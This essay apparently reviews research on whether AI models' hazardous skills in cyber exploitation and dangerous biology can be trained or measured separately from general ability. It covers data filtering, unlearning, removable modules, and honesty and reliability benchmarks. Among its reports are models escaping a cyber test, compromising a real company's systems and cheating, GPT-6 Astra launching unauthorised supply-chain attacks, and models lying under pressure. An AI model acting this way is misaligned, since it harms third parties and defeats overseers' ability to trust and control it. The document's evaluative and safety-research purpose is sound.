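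### Where Anthropic thinks the skill came from

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* summarises Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview became good at hacking without training on security tasks, as a result of its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Permission tests for a repair agent measure two of these skills, coding and autonomy. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's work on improving the useful skills also produced the dangerous one.

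This is a developer's account of its own model, and outsiders can't check it. It is also unclear what counts as a security task. Many bugs in real projects are security bugs, so a model trained to fix ordinary code has probably seen plenty of them. Anthropic also attributes the general jump to specific advances by its human researchers, but it shared only some of the details with external reviewers and has kept the rest confidential.

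Even if the account is right about how exploitation arose in one model, it doesn't show whether training could have produced the same coding ability without exploitation. Finding out would require training two versions of the model that differ only in what they learn about security.

### Do models that lag in general also lag in hacking?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have generally been some months behind the best closed models. If hacking ability follows general ability, they should be about as far behind in hacking.

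AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

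AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cites outside data that put open models' general lag at four to eight months. So in 2025 open models may have been slightly further behind in hacking than in general, perhaps by two months, but the ranges overlap so much that there may be no difference. AISI cautions that its own comparison covers only cyber tasks and can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

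The longer cyber tests show a larger gap. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold, and nobody defends the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a step up from its predecessors, and The Decoder reports that it was the first model to take over the whole network. A later version succeeded in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three.

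GLM-5.2 got only about as far on this network as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. AISI can't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. If the problem was keeping a plan going, this hazard test would mostly measure the same general ability that lets an agent work overnight on software, which permission tests already measure.

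A recent result suggests that hacking ability can lag for reasons that don't affect coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 is far behind the leading American models on exploits, and offers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, as a possible explanation. If the other model's filters block requests for exploits, the new model would presumably learn more of that model's coding skill than its hacking skill. Training would then have separated the two abilities without anyone planning it.

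### Biology exams follow the general score

Biology looked more promising because the four-axis index put dangerous biology questions on a different axis from software repair. Those questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. It is a proxy because a model only answers questions and doesn't carry out any step of making a weapon.

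In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely WMDP scores follow general ability. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks merely measure general ability, because a developer could present an ordinary improvement on such a benchmark as progress in safety. As their measure of general ability, they used the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then compared how this measure and each safety benchmark ranked the models.

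They scored WMDP in reverse, so a model got a higher safety score for answering fewer questions correctly. The correlations with general ability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. More capable models therefore tended to have more knowledge that could be misused.

The three WMDP correlations with the general score are almost exactly what one would expect from three more ordinary benchmarks. If the general score accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks it averages, a typical one of them correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing the WMDP correlations with 0.675, the average correlation between two ordinary benchmarks. That comparison makes WMDP seem more closely tied to general ability than ordinary tests are to each other, but an average of twelve tests contains less noise than any single test,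 so everything correlates with it more strongly.

The scores agree partly because the twelve benchmarks behind the general score include medical exam questions and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, so the general score already covers some biology. The wide range of model sizes, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, also raises the correlation. Among models whose general scores have half the standard deviation, a correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.67, so two similar models could still differ in what they know about dangerous biology.

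Developers could also deliberately make a model's WMDP score differ from its general score by removing the knowledge that WMDP tests. Unless they do, a new model's WMDP score adds little information beyond its general score. A company that restricted its repair agent because of a high WMDP biology score would mostly be restricting it for being a strong model.

### What happens in the laboratory

A model's high exam score signals danger only if the model can help someone do something harmful. Researchers can test this by giving one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing what they achieve.

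AI helps substantially with written work. CSIS cites an AISI study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* (2025) reports this as "almost five times more likely", a common mistake that confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high.

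Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a sequence of practical laboratory tasks using either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the whole sequence. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed it, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet to about six in favour of AI, and six points would have nearly doubled the success rate. Transformer reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with access to AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, so the evidence on practical work is mixed.

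Arithmetic can partly reconcile the protocol study with the trial. Suppose the work has five stages and a novice with the internet has a 58% chance of completing each one, so the chance of finishing is 0.58⁵, or about 6.6%. If an AI model raises success at the planning stage to 90% but doesn't improve the other four, which depend on manual skill, the chance of finishing rises to only 10.2%. A study of written plans would find a large improvement, but a trial with 153 people would probably not detect the change. For half of the novices to finish, they would need about an 87% chance of completing each stage.

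Trials are also slow. The models in this one were about a year old by the time CSIS discussed it in the summer of 2026. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can give it a multiple-choice exam in an afternoon, which is one reason hazard thresholds tend to be based on tests of the model alone.

### Why the danger need not follow the score

CSIS explains the difference using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that actor can use to reach it, including money, equipment, training and materials, and an AI model adds some of the missing rungs. A general rise in model ability adds rungs of knowledge and planning for everyone, but whether an actor reaches the gate depends on which rungs were missing. A novice without a laboratory might get far better answers from next year's model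 and be no closer to making a pathogen, while a well-equipped team that lacked one piece of expertise could become able to make one after a modest improvement in the model.

Scores on a hazard benchmark can therefore track general ability even if the actual danger does not. The danger may stay flat for several generations of models because of a physical obstacle, then rise quickly for actors who already have everything else they need. A benchmark tests only the model, but the danger depends as much on the actors and their resources.

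Cyber attacks involve fewer physical steps than biological ones. The attacker's tools and the target are both programs, so a model that can complete the steps in a test can often complete them outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its internal cyber tests had broken out of the test environment, gained access to the internet and compromised systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they used a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. AISI's warning that success on its undefended networks is weak evidence of success on real, defended ones still applies in general, but here models got into a real company's systems during a hazard test.

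Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Disclosures come mostly from defenders, and Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase reflects how much more searching they could do. The increase is still a sign that skill on these tasks has consequences outside benchmarks within weeks.

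The same general improvement can affect cyber risk and chemical and biological risk very differently. Mythos Preview, the repair agent of spring 2026, became much more dangerous in cyber, and Anthropic withheld it from general release largely for that reason. On known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged the model more capable than earlier ones but its profile "effectively similar" for the purposes of the overall risk assessment. This is a developer's judgement that takes existing safeguards into account, so it doesn't mean that the model's knowledge had stopped improving.

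General scores can also miss a biological danger. In August 2026, researchers used models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. According to CSIS, they synthesised nearly 300 and found that 16 worked. These viruses don't infect people, and the project needed experts, a laboratory and extensive screening. Genome models like these can't repair software or answer exam questions, so they would fail every permission test and score near the bottom of a general index. A rule that restricts only models with high general scores wouldn't apply to them.

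## Training experiments that try to remove dangerous skills and keep useful ones

Researchers have to change how models are trained to find out whether skill at repairing software and skill at exploiting it must rise together. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model the same way, except that one never sees material about exploits. If that copy repairs software just as well but is much worse at exploiting it, the two skills can be trained separately. This would be true even if their scores correlated at 0.95 across every model on the market, because that correlation only describes the models developers have chosen to build.

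A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one, because the developer's filter may have missed half of the exploit material or removed a lot of useful code, and a better filter might have worked. A success can also mislead if the original model had little exploitation skill to lose.

Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training text, suppressing dangerous knowledge in a trained model, and confining knowledge of a subject to parameters they can delete. Most of these experiments concern biology or medicine, and the models are far smaller than those companies now use as agents.

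### Leaving material out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous biology out of models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering their pretraining data. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text from about 15,000 papers on biology that someone could misuse. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a second model checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the filtered models weren't at a disadvantage from having less data.

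O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark, but they first had to repair the test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a version that checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options side by side.

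| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing earns 25%, so the weaker filter removed half of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice version and most of it on the other version. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may come from skill at ruling out bad options. The weaker filter also seems to have improved the general average, mainly through a test of guessing the last word of a passage, which removing virology papers shouldn't help with. Differences of a few points may therefore just be variation between training runs, in which case the experiment couldn't have detected a small loss of general ability.

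The filter caught a lot of legitimate biology. Its list of terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and the name of a common laboratory enzyme. When the researchers tested the list on a varied set of labelled documents, more than half of those it flagged were harmless. A company that wanted a software agent could accept this, but one that wanted a medical research assistant would lose much of the biology knowledge the assistant needed.

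Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a more selective filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and discarded documents that scored above a threshold. They then trained a model, which they describe only as medium-sized, on the rest. It scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for a matching model trained on unfiltered text, so filtering removed a third of the above-chance score. There was no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, or on ordinary chemistry and biology questions. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, performance on chemistry and biology fell most.

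Chen and colleagues also tried a filter with a second check by a much larger model, which had been the best at recognising harmful documents in a preliminary test. This filter failed, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the preliminary test was misleading, because a language model had written its documents and they didn't resemble real web pages. Anyone who had tried only this filter might have concluded that dangerous knowledge can't be separated from the rest.

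Both studies show that some separation is possible, but they removed a little knowledge from models that didn't have much. The unfiltered models scored 34% and 43%, while the best current model scores 88% on WMDP biology. A model that strong might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard an entire article on indoor farming, even if only one sentence mentions salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology. This is a hard test because the two subjects are closely related.

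A classifier first marks each medical token, using the words on both sides of it because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term. The researchers tried letting the model read the marked tokens without training it to predict them, and also tried replacing them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions after token filtering. They did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. When asked about common health problems, they still used medical words, but almost always wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

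Rathi and Radford also measured *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. With the placeholder treatment, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. In a comparison of smaller models, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering that removed the same amount of medicine.

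The four-axis index gave no reason to think that skill in dangerous biology could be separated from skill in ordinary science. Medical and biological skills are presumably linked in the same way, yet Rathi and Radford removed most medical ability with only a small loss of ability in biology.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging for its use on large models, but the models tested were all small, and the trend could weaken once models reason well enough to infer what was filtered out.

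Developers already filter their pretraining data to some extent. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered the data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the companies don't disclose how much they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't use the released models as evidence about whether dangerous skills can be separated from useful ones.

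### Suppressing knowledge after training

Unlearning takes less computation, because a developer can apply it to a finished model. "The WMDP Benchmark" (2024) introduced an early and influential method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It uses two collections of text, one on the subject to remove and one on other subjects. A short round of further training pushes the model's internal activity on the first collection towards a random pattern, while keeping its activity on the second as it was. The model can no longer process the unwanted subject properly but should otherwise behave normally.

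O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, a later unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity away from its original pattern. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on the multiple-choice version of WMDP, and slightly less on the other version of the test. Both methods had similarly small effects on general benchmarks. Judged by test scores alone, unlearning separates dangerous biology from general ability about as well as filtering does.

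Developers can keep a dangerous skill out of a model by never training it on the relevant material, or by confining what it learns from that material to a part they then delete. Both methods last much longer than unlearning, which suppresses a skill the model has already learned, though enough further training can undo any of the three. Unlearning is therefore weaker evidence that dangerous skills can be separated from useful ones. If a small amount of training restores a skill, unlearning probably hid most of it, and a low score on the hazard test is then poor evidence of what the model contains.

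### Confining a subject to removable parts

A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a designated place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Training normally works by making small corrections to all of a model's parameters after each batch of text. Their method changes this as follows:

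1. Before training, the researchers reserve a small share of the parameters in every layer for the subject they want to be able to remove.
2. When the text is about that subject, they compute the corrections as usual but apply only those to the reserved parameters.
3. When the text is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
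4. When they aren't sure what the text is about, they train the whole model normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The researchers tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given level of general knowledge. This was also true at any given level of knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the other neighbouring subjects. The masked model learned general material about 6% less efficiently.

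Masking can work better than never showing the model the text, because filters miss some of it. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns some biology from it. With masking, the reserved parameters have already specialised in biology, so they absorb most of what the model learns from an unrecognised article, and the researchers then delete those parameters. Shilov and colleagues saw this happen when they removed Spanish from a bilingual model after deliberately leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

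A successor to this method, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), handles several subjects at once. It adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module, and in the main experiment it also trained the shared core half of the time. After training, the developer can switch each subject's modules on or off, which gives one model 16 possible configurations. For example, a hospital laboratory could have virology switched on while it stays off for everyone else.

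The researchers measured success with a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In an 800-million-parameter model, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and the model was nearly as good as an ordinary one on everything else. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, switching off modules lowered the ratio for removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering lowered it only to 0.85. The gap between removed and kept subjects also widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

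Roland and colleagues tested only how well their models predict text, so nobody knows how much removing the module would reduce success at an actual task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the same work, says the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

Both methods have to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move dangerous knowledge that a model already has. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Developers add or set aside some experts for the hazardous subject and freeze the parts that all tokens share. Hazardous text then trains only these experts, while general text can't reach them and trains only the others. Training no longer reinforces the hazardous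 knowledge in the other experts, so that knowledge should gradually decay.

### Specialised knowledge and shared skills

All the clear successes so far involve removing knowledge of a subject (dangerous biology, medicine or Spanish). As suggested in the first section, such specialised knowledge should be easier to remove than a skill that ordinary work also requires. Some evidence supports this, but most of it is indirect.

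Filtering training data does the most damage to subjects closely related to the material removed. Removing medicine slightly reduced performance in biology but not in physics or philosophy, and Anthropic's more aggressive filters hurt chemistry and biology before anything else. The damage would probably be greater where dangerous and useful skills overlap as much as exploitation and repair do.

A small experiment by Roland and colleagues gives an idea of how much a model can learn about a subject without ever reading about it. They trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories sorted by topic, and tried to remove topics such as alien encounters:

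| | Compute ratio, ordinary topics | Compute ratio, optional topics kept | Compute ratio, optional topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The filtered model was trained without any stories on the removed topics, yet it reached an average ratio of 0.78. It had learned most of what it needed from other stories, since a story about aliens mostly uses the same words and plots. No filter can remove this knowledge without removing the other stories too. For technical subjects, the share of knowledge learned from other text seems to shrink as models grow. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn general features of language, while larger ones learn more from the subject itself.

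Exploitation may be more like the children's stories. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, which made up 0.25% of the training text. The core learned from all of the ordinary code, which made up about 15%. Switching off the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but the core keeps whatever it learned from the code about how programs fail. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible with any method when skills overlap substantially.

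The experiments come closest to testing a shared skill with Lisp, because the core still learns other programming languages. But predicting Lisp code depends heavily on specialised knowledge of its notation. A model without the Lisp module could still be a good programmer, and could perhaps learn Lisp from a manual.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction, hypothesising that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. They were trying to explain why removing toxic text from training data had sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Exploiting software involves both precise knowledge and general tendencies. A filter might remove knowledge of how to get around a particular memory protection, but the habit of asking what happens when a program receives unexpected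 input is also part of ordinary debugging.

Still, a developer may not need to remove the shared part. Suppose an exploit takes five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and only the last requires knowledge that repair doesn't. The whole attack succeeds 59% of the time. If filtering lowers the last step to 30%, the attack succeeds about 20% of the time, and repair is unaffected. So training can weaken one skill without weakening the other even when they overlap by four fifths, provided that the model can't make up for the missing knowledge by reasoning or trial and error. Strong agents are good at both, so this condition is the weakest point of the argument.

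None of these experiments removed a model's ability to exploit software and then tested whether it could still repair software. Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 suggests that removing this ability would be difficult, because leaving cyber tasks out of training didn't prevent a sixfold rise in Firefox exploits. But Opus 5 could have learned the skill elsewhere, since its training presumably still included text about exploits and a great deal of code containing security bugs.

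### The attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, shortly after Mythos Preview. This attempt may come closer to the experiment needed. If it worked, Opus 4.7 should have improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in coding but not in hacking.

This is roughly what happened. The Decoder describes a big leap in coding and gains elsewhere, such as a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about office documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the model's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarises its general capabilities as ahead of Opus 4.6's and its cyber capabilities as similar.

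This is consistent with a successful reduction, but there is no matching model trained without the attempt, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the cyber scores would otherwise have been. They might have stayed flat anyway, as exploit scores did for several generations of models before Mythos Preview. In the announcement that ITPro quotes, Anthropic doesn't claim that its efforts succeeded.

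If there was a reduction, it may not have lasted beyond one model. According to Anthropic's system card, the next version, Opus 4.8, is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber evaluations with safeguards off, though still far behind Mythos Preview. A company can't plan on a gap that may depend on Anthropic repeating an experiment with each new model, especially since Anthropic hasn't published the method.

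### Looking up what the model doesn't know

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model has memorised. An agent can search the web, and its user can give it documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Models answered them first from memory and then with the relevant summary provided. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

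This doesn't restore everything. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had read the summary, so the test mostly shows that the filtered models can still find answers in a text they are given. Someone planning an attack would have to know which papers matter, combine many of them and notice what they leave out. Experts can do this because of what they already know, but a filtered model might not be able to. O'Brien and colleagues also observe that a person who can give a model a search tool can use the tool directly, so the model may add little. That argument gets weaker as agents become better at research than the people who use them.

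Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the supplied summaries. But a model that can't use biology papers is not useful to legitimate biologists either. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in leaving this ability intact, because a company that controls access to its model could open a database of sensitive papers to trusted users only.

O'Brien has since warned that filtering training data is not enough on its own for open-weight models, and that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. An agent is useful because it can find information, understand it and apply it over a long task, so tests for granting autonomy reward that ability. The better an agent does on those tests, the less protection filtering is likely to give, because the agent can find and use the information that was removed.

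For the same reason, a model's score on a hazard test depends on what it can use during the test. A filtered model that answers from memory may score at chance and appear safer than the unfiltered version. With a browser and a day to work, it might score nearly as well as that version. A repair agent usually has access to documentation and often to the internet, so a company that wants to know whether filtering has made the agent safer should give it the same access during the hazard test.

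## Whether permission can rest on reliability and conduct

A company that can't count on training to make its repair agent harmless can instead accept that the agent is able to exploit software. It can then decide how much freedom to give the agent based on how reliably it succeeds, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether it admits errors and doubts. People already treat locksmiths this way. Any competent locksmith can break into a house, so customers judge him by his record.

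The proposal is most persuasive once an agent is good enough for the job. An engineer deciding whether to let it run overnight already knows that it can fix most bugs. She doesn't know whether, when a fix fails, it will report the failure or change something it had no permission to touch, and she can't learn this from a higher general score. If reliability and conduct vary independently of ability, permission tests based on them could identify trustworthy agents at any level of exploit skill, and their results would no longer rise with those of hazard tests.

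### Safety tests that follow general ability

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 study that found weapons-related knowledge rising with general ability, also covered tests of values and conduct. Ren and colleagues measured how results on these tests correlated with the same general score across 26 chat models. On that general score, Llama-3 70B Instruct got 4.58 and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The average correlation between two ordinary benchmarks was 0.675.

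| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a language-model judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
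| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

About half of the tests followed ability closely. Among the main results on values and truthfulness, seven of thirteen correlations with ability were above 0.6. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge follow ability while tests of a model's tendencies may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring whether it holds. For the repair agent, a knowledge test would measure whether it knows that a database is off limits, and a test of tendencies would measure whether it leaves the database alone.

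Stronger models tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation is negative, but it is as strong as the average correlation between two ordinary benchmarks, so this kind of conduct wasn't independent of ability. If two scores correlate at −0.67, only about 13% of models will be above the median on both, compared with 25% if the scores are unrelated. A company looking for an able agent that would also disagree with its users would have had few to choose from.

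The low positive correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Discrim-Eval runs from about −0.06 to 0.64. A test can correlate weakly with ability simply because it is a poor test, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Whether calibration can be measured separately from accuracy sometimes depends on the formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.955. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A company that used it to select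 well-calibrated agents would mostly be selecting accurate ones.

### Honesty apart from accuracy

TruthfulQA has a similar flaw as a test of honesty. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it loses marks, although it hasn't lied. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test that separates lying from being mistaken. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes how its more than 1,500 examples work. Testers usually establish what the model believes, then pressure it to say something else and check whether it contradicts that belief. In some examples, the instructions privately supply the facts and encourage the model to give the user a false account. In a version for the repair agent, testers might tell it that a patch failed two tests and ask it to reassure the customer.

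Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't more honest. Leading models that did well on earlier truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. Researchers could also make models more honest by intervening in their internal activity. So it seems that this kind of honesty can be at least partly measured and trained separately from ability.

But in some of MASK's examples, a model that lies is also following instructions, so the benchmark measures what a model does when honesty and obedience conflict. An overnight agent that hides a failed repair, by contrast, may do so without any encouragement. The results also come from models from early 2025 or earlier, which did far less unsupervised work than current agents.

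### Occasional and dependable success

Dependability is easier to define than honesty. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about a tenth as long. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length, and extending the curve through these two points gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. This is only an extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks could distort it, but a company planning unattended work should care more about the high-reliability end of the curve than about the 50% horizon.

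An 80% horizon doesn't necessarily add information to a 50% horizon, though. If the curve is equally steep for every model, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each one, and both rank models in the same order. Requiring 80% success would then only postpone permission. With horizons doubling about every four months, the delay would be about 14 months.

Nor do time horizons show whether a model can repeat its successes. A 50% success rate could mean that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, or that every task is a coin toss. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this directly. They took 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each five times on every task of two benchmarks. GAIA consists of research and file-handling tasks for a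 general assistant, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. If p is the share of runs in which a model solves a given task,

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task is equally accurate, but its true consistency is 0.04. The engineer could keep the first agent away from the four tasks it fails, but she would have to check everything the second one does.

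The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail, asked the agents how confident they were, and had a language model look for broken rules:

| Property | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same result when repeating a task | Little improvement |
| Same success rate after rewording the instructions | Modest improvement |
| Same success rate when tools fail | Already near the maximum for most models |
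| Stated confidence matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Improvement on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Keeping to the rules (τ-bench) | Far fewer violations, fewest in the most capable models |

The proposal gets mixed support. Consistency did vary separately from ability, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The formula may be partly responsible as well, because a weak model that fails every time gets full marks for consistency. Rule-keeping improved along with ability, so a permission test based on it might have chosen much the same models as an ordinary benchmark. (The cleaned-up version of τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.)

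Their overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. This small rise is more significant than it looks, because a third of the score is a Brier score, which should rise with accuracy even if calibration doesn't improve. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence gets 0.76 on their version, and one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence gets 0.91, although both are perfectly calibrated.

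Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability separately would be redundant for a perfect agent, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. They reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work, and they expect this to remain true because new benchmarks keep getting harder. Their argument is convincing for difficult work, but on a narrow and easy job an able agent may already be close enough to perfect that a consistency test adds nothing. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial environment, with stricter requirements for more autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone.

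### Two tests of scope with opposite results

Following an airline's refund policy is very different from staying within scope during a hacking task. In September 2026, AISI published a test of the latter. It gave OpenAI models a security exercise in a simulated environment, turned off the filters that would normally block attacks outside the exercise's scope, and counted how often the models carried out such attacks without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

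A completed attack takes skill as well as a willingness to exceed the scope, so the rise in completed attacks doesn't by itself show that conduct got worse as ability improved. The results would have been the same if both models had tried in 40% of runs, with Astra finishing 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%. AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised activities more often than the older models, so willingness probably increased too, but the rates of completed attacks don't show by how much. A conduct test meant to be independent of ability should count attempts.

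OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office settings.

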